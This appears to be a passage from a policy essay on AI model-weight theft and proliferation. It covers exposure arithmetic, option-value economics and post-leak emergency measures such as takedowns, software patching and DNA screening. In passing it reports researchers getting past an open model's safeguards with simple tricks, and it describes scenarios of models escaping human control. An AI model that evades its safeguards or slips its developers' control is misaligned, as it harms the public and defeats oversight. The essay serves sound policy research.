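If there is no theft, attackers get the capability after *g* months, when an open model matches the closed one. The defences are ready after *d* months. Exposure therefore lasts max(0, *d* − *g*) months, which means *d* − *g* if the open model arrives before the defences, and zero if the defences arrive first. If there is a theft, exposure begins immediately and lasts *d* months. The difference is what the theft adds:

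*d* − max(0, *d* − *g*) = min(*d*, *g*)

In words, a theft adds the catch-up gap or the defence time, whichever is shorter.

| Catch-up gap (*g*) | Defence time (*d*) | Exposure without theft | Exposure with theft | Added by the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 9 months | 2.5 months | 9 months | 6.5 months |
| 6.5 months | 4 months | 0 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 0 | 9 months | 9 months |

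The 6.5 months is the middle of Epoch AI's estimate for hacking, and the 12 months could represent an internal model. The defence times are only illustrations.

In the first row the doubt is partly right, since society would have been exposed for 2.5 months even without the theft. In the other two rows the theft causes all of the exposure, because others would have got the capability only after the defences were ready. The doubt therefore applies only if rivals catch up before society can protect itself, and even then the theft lengthens the exposure by the whole catch-up gap.

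Nobody has a good estimate of the defence time for hacking. Vulnerability disclosures were still rising steeply in October, six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Lambert expects them to take a long time to level off. This suggests that the defence time is longer than six months. If *d* is clearly longer than *g*, the theft adds *g* months whatever the exact value of *d*, so a government does not need to know *d* precisely.

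The date of the theft matters too. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in July instead of April, GLM-5.3 would have been only about a month away, and defenders would already have made some of the repairs. Both numbers and the harm would have been smaller.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that society is fully vulnerable for *d* months and fully protected afterwards. In practice, defenders fix the worst problems first and society becomes safer gradually. Suppose vulnerability falls linearly from full to zero over nine months. With a theft, the total exposure equals 4.5 months at full vulnerability. Without one, attackers don't get the capability until 6.5 months have passed, and the total is only about a third of a month. The theft makes the exposure 13 times as large, compared with 3.6 times under the formula's assumption, because the months it adds are the first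 ones, when defences are weakest.

The formula also gives the same weight to a month in which one thief has the model as to a month in which everyone has it. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.2% a month with a single holder and 2% a month with the whole public. An extra 6.5 months would then add a risk of about 1.3% in the first case and 12% in the second. Some thieves could instead pose a higher risk than the public. A hostile state, for example, has skills and money that most members of the public lack, though it may also fear retaliation.

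The open model that catches up may have better safeguards than the stolen one. Moonshot, for example, tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although it removed only a small part of them. If such efforts worked, an open model could match a closed one in general ability while remaining less dangerous, and open models would take longer to catch up in the dangerous capability. So far, safeguards on open models have worked poorly. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of attempts, and in some tests every time, using simple tricks that failed against Claude models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

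For some harms there may be no adequate defence. The defence time is then infinite, and the formula gives *g* as the exposure that the theft adds, assuming that society would have been permanently exposed anyway once an open model caught up. That assumption may be wrong, because open models catch up when companies decide to build and publish them, and governments might use the months before that happens to persuade or compel them not to. If they succeeded, there would be no open equivalent, *g* would also be infinite, and the theft would cause permanent exposure that could have been avoided.

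A stolen model could also help the thief build better ones, a benefit the formula leaves out. Mills's sources say that the unreleased models have made rapid advances in AI research. A state that obtained one could use it to speed up its own programme, and would keep that advantage after an open model had matched the stolen one.

### Which models' loss would change the most

Stealing Claude Fable 5.1 today would change little, because K3.1 Pro is about as capable overall and anyone can download it. A government should still compare the two on the particular danger it is worried about, since models with the same overall score can differ in hacking or biology. A theft would also change little if defenders had nearly finished their work, even if no open model were close in capability.

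The best public models are an intermediate case. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's chart, 31 points above K3.1 Pro, so a thief would gain a real lead. If recent experience is a guide, that lead would last months rather than years. The case for emergency action depends on whether the model has a dangerous capability that open models lack, and on how much defenders could do before an open model caught up.

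The theft of an unreleased model with such a capability would make the most difference, especially if the danger were biological and defences would take years. The thief would have a longer lead, and the outside world would have had little or no time to prepare. A government could not estimate *g* or *d* for a model it had never heard of, so the developer would need to tell it what the model can do before anyone steals the model.

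## Why act on an irreversible step before anyone is hurt?

When somebody steals the weights of a dangerous model, the government loses the chance to decide later, with better information, who should be able to use it. Economists have studied similar losses since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about forests and pollution. They found that being able to decide later has a value of its own. It can be worth giving up a benefit to keep that ability, even if nobody has been hurt yet and perhaps nobody ever will be.

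### The argument from lost options

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) sets out their reasoning. The authorities do not yet know how much people will come to value the forest. If they preserve it and later learn that the timber matters more, they can still cut it down, but they cannot bring it back once they have cut it. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

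Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result, using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain quantity with its average and then choose the option that looks best. Henry proved that this leads them to take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

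Such planners overlook what economists call quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older concept, option value, which depends on people disliking risk.

Fisher later listed three conditions for this extra value, which Sunstein quotes. The future costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink over time, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. The open release of a new model usually meets all three, since nobody is sure what the model can do, tests and experience will reveal more, and nobody can take the weights back.

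However, an irreversible loss justifies early action only if it is also serious. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working will never get that afternoon back, but that loss calls for no special precautions. A proliferation trigger therefore needs to require a dangerous capability as well as irreversible spread.

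### A worked example

Suppose it is January, and nobody has yet tested Kestrel, an invented model. Its developer can publish the weights now or keep them until the tests in March. The numbers below are also invented and represent gains and losses to society as a whole.

Publishing now brings a benefit of 10 by March. After that, there is an 80% chance that Kestrel proves safe and brings another 20, and a 20% chance that it proves dangerous and causes a loss of 100. Publishing now is therefore worth:

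10 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = 6

By waiting until March, the developer gives up the early benefit of 10. It then publishes Kestrel if the model is safe, gaining 20, and keeps the weights if it is dangerous, gaining nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 = 16, which is more than publishing now is worth.

If the developer could learn nothing from the March tests, it would face the same odds as before. Publishing in March would be worth 16 − 20 = −4, so the developer would do better never to publish, which is worth 0. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, or 16 − 0 = 16.

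Henry described this mistake. A planner who considers only averages values publishing at 6 and waiting at 0, and so publishes. Expecting to learn something raises the value of waiting to 16, which makes waiting the better choice.

The quasi-option value is not quite the same as the overall value of the tests. Hanemann (1989) draws this distinction in *Information and the concept of option value*. Without the tests, the best choice would be to publish now, for a value of 6. With them, the best choice is to wait, for a value of 16, so the tests add 10.

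#### Which numbers matter

Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss if it is, and *B* the benefit of publishing early. Waiting is better whenever

*pL* > *B*

In the example this is 20 > 10. The gain of 20 from a safe model doesn't appear in the formula, because the developer gets it either way. The great medical benefits of a safe Kestrel are therefore a reason to release it immediately only if delay would lose or reduce them. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) credits the economist Ben Bernanke with this "bad news principle", which holds that only the outcome that would make someone regret having committed affects the value of waiting.

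The table shows what happens when the chance of danger changes and everything else stays the same.

| Chance that Kestrel is dangerous | Publish now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| 10% | 18 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 50% | −30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100% | −90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quasi-option value is highest when the danger is quite uncertain and falls to zero when it is certain. If everyone knows that Kestrel is dangerous, there is nothing left to learn about whether to publish it, and the expected harm is reason enough to withhold the weights. The argument from lost options is therefore strongest for models whose danger is unproven, and a proliferation trigger that covers only models with a proven dangerous capability leaves out many of them. The argument can still apply to a model with a proven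 capability, because a government may be uncertain about how much harm would follow and how quickly defenders could prepare.

### What if waiting teaches too little?

The example assumes perfect tests, but real ones can miss a dangerous capability. Suppose the tests pass every safe model but catch only half of the dangerous ones. The developer would then publish a dangerous Kestrel 10% of the time, and waiting would be worth 16 − 10 = 6, the same as publishing now. With these numbers, a delay is worthwhile only if the tests catch more than half of the dangerous models.

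People may also learn more by releasing a model than by withholding it. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption is reasonable for a forest but less so for an AI model, because thousands of outside users try things that the developer's testers never thought of. If nobody could learn anything about Kestrel without publishing it, waiting would have no value and publishing would be the better choice.

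However, the developer can get much of this information by hosting the model. Suppose that hosting Kestrel until March provides 7 of the 10 units of early benefit, does no serious harm and teaches the developer as much as the tests would. Hosting it first and deciding in March is then worth 7 + 16 = 23, far more than either other choice. Hosting carries some risk, but the developer can still withdraw the model. The developer therefore has to justify an open release by what it adds to hosting, such as letting researchers study the weights directly.

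### When the prospect of learning favours caution

People who expect to learn more should be more careful in the meantime, but only under certain conditions. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows that this holds for an all-or-nothing choice. Better information can improve the result for a developer that has kept its weights, but not for one that has published them, which has no decision left to make about publishing. So if keeping the weights is the best choice when the developer expects to learn a little, it is still the best choice when it expects to learn a lot.

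Other choices are a matter of degree. Epstein also considered a person deciding how much to spend before learning what return her savings will earn. If she will soon know more, she has a reason to save more now, because she can't get back money she has spent. But she will also manage her savings better with that information, so she can worry less and spend more today. Her preferences determine which effect is stronger.

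*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) found the same conflict in a problem closer to regulation. In its model, people use a product that may be toxic, and the damage depends on their total use. Scientists learn more about the toxicity between periods. People have a reason to carry on as normal for now, because they can adjust once the results help them understand the danger. But waiting for the results also exposes them to a wider range of possible futures, which is a reason to cut back.

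The answer depends on two properties of *v*(*x*), the utility people get from consuming an amount *x*. Risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much they dislike uncertainty. Prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly they save when the future becomes riskier. For a common family of utility functions, the prospect of learning makes people cut back now only if

*P* > 2*A*

In the simplest case, *A* = γ/*x* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*x*, where the constant γ measures risk aversion. The condition then becomes γ < 1. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the theory doesn't settle the question for real societies.

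They then made the accumulation irreversible, so that people could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed. When γ was 1, the prospect of learning had no effect by itself, but irreversibility made people cut present use once they expected good enough information. When γ was 0.5, the best information they considered reduced present use from 10 units to 4 without irreversibility, and to less than 2 with it. When γ was 2, the effects opposed each other, and better information could raise or lower present use.

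A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that irreversibility favours keeping options open in more cases than economists had recognised. It identifies an exception when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

The argument from lost options is stronger for the spread of one model's weights than for the pace of AI development as a whole. How fast to develop AI, or how many capable models to release over a decade, is a matter of degree, and the prospect of learning could favour either speed or restraint. Whether one particular file gets out is much closer to all-or-nothing, so Epstein's simple proof applies.

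### Emergency measures can be irreversible too

The main objection is that caution also has irreversible effects. Sunstein writes that we often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". He gives the example of a country that burns less coal to slow climate change and builds nuclear power stations instead. The power stations carry irreversible risks of their own, and the country cannot recover the money it spent on the change.

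Declaring an AI emergency would have similar drawbacks. If a government stops a company from releasing or using a model, patients may go without a treatment the model would have helped find. The company may lose investors and staff who do not return when the order ends. An operation to disrupt a foreign group's computers could start a conflict. Destroying the weights to keep them from a thief also removes the option of using the model if it turns out to be safe, unless the developer pays to train it again.

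In the worked example, suppose that holding Kestrel back costs 12 that nobody can recover. Waiting is now worth 16 − 12 = 4, less than the 6 from publishing immediately. The break-even cost is 10. If *c* is the unrecoverable cost, the rule becomes:

*pL* > *B* + *c*

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) derives a rule of this kind for businesses. A firm should make an irreversible investment only when it would lose more by waiting than it expects to gain from new information. Here, deferring release loses 10 + 12 = 22, while the information gained by waiting avoids an expected loss of 20.

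*L* should also exclude any loss that would happen without the release, since an equally dangerous open model may soon appear anyway. If half of the loss of 100 would happen regardless, *pL* falls to 10, the same as the early benefit, and even a small disadvantage to holding back would make release the better choice.

#### How much of the cost can a government get back?

Pindyck's study of pollution policy gives an example of how close the balance can be. A policy costs $2 billion and would eliminate 300,000 tons of emissions a year. The pollution now costs society $20 per ton a year. In ten years, society will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely.

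Pindyck calculates that waiting is worth about $87 million more than adopting the policy at once, even though an ordinary comparison favours adopting it, with expected benefits of $2.5 billion against a cost of $2 billion. Waiting might save that cost if the pollution proves less harmful than people feared. He values the advantages of waiting at $1.33 billion and those of acting early at $1.24 billion.

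Either of two changes reverses this result. If the pollution decays half as quickly, so that the damage lasts longer, acting early is worth $1.49 billion, which is more than waiting is worth. Acting early is also better, by $98 million, if society can recover 90% of the policy's cost by cancelling it after ten years. With Pindyck's numbers, acting early becomes better than waiting once society can recover about three-quarters of the cost.

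Governments can design emergency orders with this in mind. A data centre under a 30-day lockdown can return to normal afterwards, having lost a month of some of its work. A forced sale of the company, or a public accusation against a foreign state, is much harder to reverse. The case for acting on incomplete evidence is therefore much stronger for temporary measures, provided that they end. If a government keeps renewing a temporary order, the order's *c* is larger than it first seemed.

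Another Pindyck paper, *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), seems less encouraging for early action. More uncertainty always led to more delay in his models, because adopting a policy commits society to all of the policy's future costs, while a short delay adds only a little pollution. He acknowledges that treating the whole cost as unrecoverable may be extreme.

One more day of emissions barely changes the climate, but one more day of poor security can let out the whole file of model weights. A short lockdown is also easier to undo than the policies in Pindyck's models. Both differences favour acting early, at least when there is good reason to think a theft is close.

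### The argument runs out once the weights are out

The argument from lost options supports acting just before the weights spread, while the government can still preserve the option of preventing it. This is awkward for the proliferation trigger, because that option is gone once everyone has the weights.

After a theft, the government may learn whether the stolen model is harmless or very dangerous, but it can no longer use that knowledge to decide whether to release the weights. The theft eliminates the quasi-option value of keeping them contained, which is the value of being able to learn more before making an irreversible choice.

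This weakens one possible defense of the trigger, that the spread has already removed choices the government had the day before. The spread does remove those choices, which may explain why it feels like an emergency, but a loss that nobody can recover is not in itself a reason to commit resources. The more irreversible the spread is, the more effort is justified to prevent it, and the less anyone can achieve by trying to reverse it. Action after the spread needs another justification, such as limiting the harm the copies will do.

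The timing is the same in environmental law. Sunstein notes that US federal agencies must report on any irreversible commitment of resources that a project would involve. The courts require agencies to prepare these reports before making the commitment, while the findings could still change the decision.

In Kestrel's timeline, the argument therefore applies in May, when the government learns of the planned theft, but not in the same way in June, when the weights are gone. A trigger that covered only completed spread would activate just after the best reason for it had passed. The most important words in the definition are "or are about to", which let the trigger activate before the weights spread.

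Acting in May means acting on a warning of theft that may be false. Suppose that a lockdown does 12 units of harm and would certainly stop the theft, that a dangerous Kestrel would do 100 units of harm in the thief's hands, and that the public gains nothing from a theft. If the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the expected harm from a theft is 20, so the lockdown is worthwhile only if the warning is more than 60% likely to be right. If the tests in March have already shown that Kestrel is dangerous, that threshold falls to 12%. The government can therefore act on much weaker intelligence about thieves when it already knows what the model can do.

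The government may still have options after a theft. If one group has the weights and has not passed them on, the government can still try to prevent a public release, and the argument for acting before an irreversible step applies to that release too. If the thief's way in is still open, the government can also try to protect the developer's other models.

### Points of no return that nobody can see

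Barnett argues that a government that plans to act at the last moment probably won't recognise that moment. Nobody knows how widely AI chips can spread before governments can no longer track them, or how to measure whether a model could start producing dangerous successors by itself. Before a developer trains a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. People may discover such a threshold only after they have crossed it, so he recommends acting early instead of waiting for clearer signals.

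This argument is a good reply to people who want to wait for damage, but it gives only limited support to the proliferation trigger. The spread of weights is one of the easier thresholds to detect, at least when a developer publishes them, but it is much harder to tell whether the model is dangerous enough for the spread to matter. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that people could later modify to cause catastrophic harm, or that could substantially help to build a more dangerous model. If the weights of such a model spread before anyone recognises what it could become, a trigger that requires a known dangerous capability will not be met when the irreversible step happens.

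Barnett's own conclusion is that governments should act earlier still. He thinks a successful policy would most likely prevent the training of such models, because controlling everyone who could run one is so much harder. For now, he recommends steps that would make a later halt possible:

- finding out where the AI chips are, and building location tracking into new ones;
- encouraging small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips;
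- keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places;
- requiring developers to report what their models can do, perhaps with resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

He says these measures would cost relatively little and would not halt AI development. They resemble a proposal by the judge Richard Posner, whom Sunstein quotes, to cut greenhouse gas emissions modestly now as a way of "purchasing an option" to slow warming more cheaply later. A legislature could pass most of the AI measures as ordinary laws, without waiting for a trigger.

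The argument from unseen thresholds needs a limit. Sunstein has argued that a rule of taking every precaution is paralysing, because every option, including doing nothing, carries risks and so the rule forbids them all. Early restraint on AI could also cross an unseen threshold. For example, Barnett mentions that states expecting a future ban might stockpile chips so that they could carry on in secret. He considers the wide spread of chips potentially irreversible too.

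The argument also depends on researchers learning something during the pause. In the worked example, waiting without learning is worth 0, while publishing now is worth 6. A pause that didn't improve their understanding of dangerous thresholds would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were high enough, which in the example means more than 25%. Anyone who puts the chance lower and still favors a pause has to believe that people would use the time to learn more.

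The burden each measure imposes is a better guide to how early to take it. Since *c* is small for a register of chips, even a small chance of a hidden threshold can justify one. A ban on training the most capable models imposes a far larger burden, so it needs better evidence of danger or a much larger possible loss. An emergency lockdown falls between these, and its burden depends heavily on how long it lasts.

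If the government had followed Barnett's reasoning in the Kestrel case, it would have been preparing well before the developer finished training the model in January. It would have known where the chips were and what the developer was building, and it might have prevented the training. If not, it would at least have had inspectors in place before the theft.

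## What can an emergency still achieve once weights have spread?

Declaring an emergency after the weights have spread may look pointless if nobody can recall them. Wasil and colleagues come close to this view in two of their scenarios. In their theft scenario, the foreign state uses a stolen model that is very good at AI research to build stronger ones. It may lose control of these or use them to attack other countries. In their open-release scenario, making biological weapons takes less skill and money once the safeguards fail.

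In a third scenario, a model starts to escape human control while its developer still holds the weights. Wasil and colleagues list what the government should do in the first 48 hours: halt development, secure the weights and call in experts. They give no such list for the scenarios in which the weights get out, and discuss prevention instead, because they think the government would have few options by then. They conclude that most preparation should be preventive.

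That is good advice about where to spend money beforehand, but it doesn't tell a government what to do right after a theft. The government has few options for getting the weights back. But weights harm nobody until someone uses them, and the government may be able to interfere with that use.

Bernardi and colleagues take the spread of a capability as given and look for ways to reduce the harm that follows. "Avoidance" makes misuse harder or more costly, "defence" makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and "remedy" limits the consequences if it does succeed. If terrorists tried to use AI to attack a power grid, for example, avoidance could include better detection of intruders, defence could include AI tools that protect the network, and remedy could include spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

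Bengio and colleagues don't claim that any of these measures would work well. They describe current efforts of this kind as uneven and largely untested, with little evidence about how effective most of them are against AI risks. Estimates of what an emergency could achieve therefore rest mostly on reasoning about each measure.

### Measures that need control of the model

Chinese law divides the response to an emergency into four phases, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, apply to AI:

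- Prevention and preparedness: developers decide in advance which safeguards each dangerous capability will require.
- Monitoring and early warning: they test their models and watch for suspicious requests.
- Response and rescue: they fix faults, suspend access to the dangerous model and inform the authorities.
- Recovery and reconstruction: they investigate what went wrong, change their plans and rehearse for the next incident.

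Much of the third phase stops working once weights have spread. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Google, which paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after discovering a fault. Google could do this because it hosted the model. They also suggest that companies renting out computing power could cut off a model that was copying itself. That could still work after a leak if the companies knew which of their machines were running the model.

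Zhang and colleagues focus mostly on the first two phases. They compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A government that acts after the weights have spread needs measures more like fire escapes, which limit harm once a fire has started.

Shutting down the developer's own copy could make matters worse. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It restored them on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government (Hersman, 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*). If someone had already stolen Mythos 5, the same order would have left the thief's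 copy running and taken the model away from everyone else, including anyone using it to find and repair software flaws.

### When one known group has the weights

When a single known group holds the weights, the most urgent task is to stop them from spreading further. If the group is in the country, the police can arrest its members and seize their equipment. They have very little time, since a fast connection can transfer even a very large model in under an hour. Even if a copy survives, arrests can still help by removing people who knew how to use the model, and investigators may find out who was going to receive it next. Declaring an emergency probably adds little here, because the theft is already a crime and the police can get warrants without a declaration.

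If the group operates abroad, the government needs the host country's help. Police there may be willing to make the arrests, but arranging this could take days or weeks. If they refuse, an intelligence agency could try to disrupt the servers the group would use to pass the weights on. Wasil and colleagues propose disrupting an attacker's operations to prevent a theft, but the same methods could delay a sale or transfer afterwards. These methods would not reach a copy on an offline drive, and they could start a wider conflict. A group that expects to lose its copy also has a reason to send it to others first, so a clumsy operation could cause the weights to spread further.

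When a foreign state has the weights, diplomacy is the main tool left. Talks can begin within days if the two governments already have a channel for them. The victim state can threaten sanctions or offer something in return for a promise not to pass the weights on, though it cannot check whether the other state keeps that promise.

In the theft scenario, the government can also warn the country that stole the model. That country may not know that the model's safeguards were unfinished. Explaining the danger, or even sharing the missing safeguards, might be worth doing even though it would help a thief use stolen property, because both countries would suffer if the model led to a system that nobody could control.

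Punishing the thief may discourage later thefts, even though it cannot undo the first. Bernardi and colleagues point out that penalties prevent harm mainly through the threat of punishment. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the US announce beforehand that it would treat any attempt to steal powerful weights as a threat to national security. Even after the first theft, such an announcement could still protect other models.

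### Export controls after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of a published model, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage of supply that users cannot easily get around. Once anyone can download the weights, they are no longer a chokepoint, but the hardware still might be. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, names four chokepoints: chips, the networks that connect them, advanced memory and the know-how for building models. FDD (2025) argues that well-designed controls on these "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and run leading models, a more modest aim than stopping it.

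Chip controls would hardly help against people using a model for advice on making a weapon, since a single running copy may be enough for that. They would be most useful in the theft scenario, where a state needs far more chips to build better models using the stolen one.

Chip export bans work slowly against a state that has stolen model weights. The state keeps the chips it already has, so a ban imposed the day after the theft mostly affects what the state can do months or years later. A ban on renting chips to the state's companies could have an effect within days, but only at cloud companies that the government imposing the ban can force to comply.

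Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls have limited the computing power of Chinese companies, but finds that developers are adapting with more efficient methods that need less hardware for the same result. Schiffer's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. A government responding to a theft needs much less from export controls. Even a few months' delay would be worth having if defenders used the time.

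### When anyone can download the weights

After weights are released publicly, a government using emergency powers has to deal with many unknown holders. The timings below are rough judgements, since no government has tried these measures in such an emergency.

| Measure | Who must act | How soon it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the weights from major download sites | Hugging Face and similar sites | Hours |
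| Stop commercial services from running the model | Cloud companies and firms that sell access to models | Days |
| Repair vulnerable software | Software makers, then everyone who uses the software | Days for the most urgent flaws, months or more for the rest |
| Give defenders a copy of the model | The developer, or anyone with the weights and suitable hardware | Hours if they have prepared, otherwise days or weeks |
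| Screen orders for DNA | Companies that make DNA | Days where screening already exists, months elsewhere |

#### Download sites and commercial services

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a US ban could still limit the use of a model after its release. He quotes and rejects the AI reporter Tony Peng's argument that a ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad would simply download the weights. MacCarthy replies that people would still have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He expects a ban to drive the model underground, where ordinary users would find it as unattractive as anything else on the dark web.

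MacCarthy compares this to gun control, but confiscating a gun takes it out of circulation, while deleting one copy of a model leaves the same model available in every other copy. Peng is probably right about determined attackers with their own hardware. MacCarthy's argument applies better to everyone else, especially when the model is very large.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which itself publishes open-weight models. It says that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that mostly well-resourced actors can misuse them. Anyone without those resources will probably need to rent hardware or buy access from a company that runs the model. Closing those services may therefore do more good than trying to remove copies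 of the weights.

Other companies may still be able to act after the developer has lost control. The essay *Responsibility follows control* notes that a site distributing weights decides what access restrictions to provide, and that a company building a product on a model decides what data and tools the model can reach and which actions need human approval. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models but also considers the firms that provide access to them important in dealing with misuse.

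Emergency powers have practical limits. A cloud company may not know which model a customer is running on a rented machine, and the customer can rename or alter the model. Services in other countries can keep operating. MacCarthy considers these foreign services the real enforcement problem and wants the US to cooperate with China, as it already does against child abuse networks and online scam centres. An agreement reached during an emergency would probably come too late to help in the first weeks.

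US law could also block takedown orders. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials". Federal judges blocked a ban on TikTok partly on this ground in 2020, and a site that hosts published weights could make the same argument. A government that wants to order takedowns may need a different law, and it should identify that law before an emergency.

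#### Repairing software

If the model's main danger is hacking, fixing software flaws is more useful than trying to find copies, because each fix protects people against everyone who has a copy and keeps protecting them after the emergency ends.

The government can fund repairs, lend specialists and tell software makers which flaws to fix first. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, can order civilian federal agencies to install a fix, but not most private companies. Users may still be slow to install fixes, and some industrial equipment is too old to update. Operators may be able to disconnect such equipment from the internet within hours, but they then have to send staff to sites they used to control remotely.

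The first months after a theft are the most dangerous, so the order of repairs matters. A government that starts with power, water and hospitals could prevent much of the possible harm long before it has fixed every flaw.

#### Giving defenders the same model

Defenders who have the stolen model can use it to search their own systems for the flaws an attacker would find with it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to Mythos for a similar purpose, before any theft.

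The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why defenders need to arrange access to AI models in advance. The company's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried leading hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords inside the company.

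Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Its experience is also evidence that open models can be as useful to defenders as to attackers. An emergency order that banned every download could take these models away from the people trying to limit the damage, so it would need an exception for those people.

How freely a developer should share a model with defenders, such as hospitals and power companies, depends on how far the weights have spread. If anyone can download the weights, withholding them from defenders protects nobody. If only one thief has them, sending copies to hundreds of organisations creates hundreds of new ways for them to leak. The developer should then host the model for defenders and relax the safeguards that would block their work.

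#### Screening DNA orders

A biological weapon is harder to stop with software, but making one takes physical materials. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus may need to order pieces of DNA from a company. The company can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Where this screening is voluntary, an emergency order could require every company in the country to do it, though customers might turn to companies abroad or make the DNA themselves.

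Wasil and colleagues describe a more serious weakness in screening. In their open-release scenario, the model helps people design pathogens whose sequences differ from those of known weapons, so screening is less likely to detect them. Companies could use AI to predict what a sequence might do instead of checking what it resembles, but developing this method would take longer than compiling a list of forbidden sequences. Checks on customers would help in the meantime because they do not depend on recognising the sequence.

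Governments are also less prepared for biological threats from AI than for hacking. Hersman notes that cybersecurity has organisations through which companies and the government share information, while no comparable arrangements exist for biological risks. Companies that make DNA might therefore learn too late that a model could help someone evade their checks.

### Protecting the models that have not spread

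After one model's weights have spread, the developer and its rivals probably still have other models that are secure. A thief who broke in once may be able to do so again, and rival laboratories may have the same weakness. The argument from lost options applies fully to these other models, because their weights have not yet spread.

The first steps can be quick. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials in the same week that it detected the attack on its systems. An AI developer could do the same, limit how many staff can access its weights, and block large transfers out of its network. More thorough protection takes much longer. Wasil and colleagues recommend keeping the most dangerous models in data centres with no connection to outside networks, and a company can't build such data centres in a week.

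Rivals can only close the same gap if somebody tells them about it. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three other companies have agreed to share information about risks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But Hersman warns that US law discourages some of the most important exchanges. Export-control rules can make it a crime to share findings that could help someone build a weapon, so companies may think it safer not to share them. They may also worry that pooling information would break competition law.

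She proposes a permanent centre where officials and company staff with security clearances could exchange classified information about threats. Congress would probably have to change some of the rules. The government could not do all this in the days after a theft. She describes its handling of Mythos in June as a "pickup game" in which both sides invented the rules as they went.

This kind of preparation makes a later emergency declaration more useful. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular drills and plans that include simple flowcharts and contact details for AI companies, cloud companies and security officials. Few such plans seem to exist for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a suitable emergency response plan for AI developers and the US government among its priority research questions.

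### When the measures are worth their cost

Suppose that a dangerous model is out and there is a 20% chance that someone will use it to cause a disaster. All the numbers here are invented. The disaster would cause a loss of 100, so the expected loss is:

0.2 × 100 = 20

An emergency programme of repairs and other defences would cost 5 and reduce the loss from a disaster to 40. The expected loss would fall by 12, to 0.2 × 40 = 8, so society would gain 7 after paying for the programme.

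This calculation says nothing about getting the weights back or about preserving the choice of whether to release them. The case for acting now rests entirely on reducing damage. If *p* is the chance of disaster, *L* the loss without the programme, *M* the loss with it and *k* its cost, the programme is worthwhile when:

*p*(*L* − *M*) > *k*

With a 20% chance and a cost of 5, it has to reduce the loss by more than 25. The next table shows how the result changes if the programme becomes less effective, for example because it starts late.

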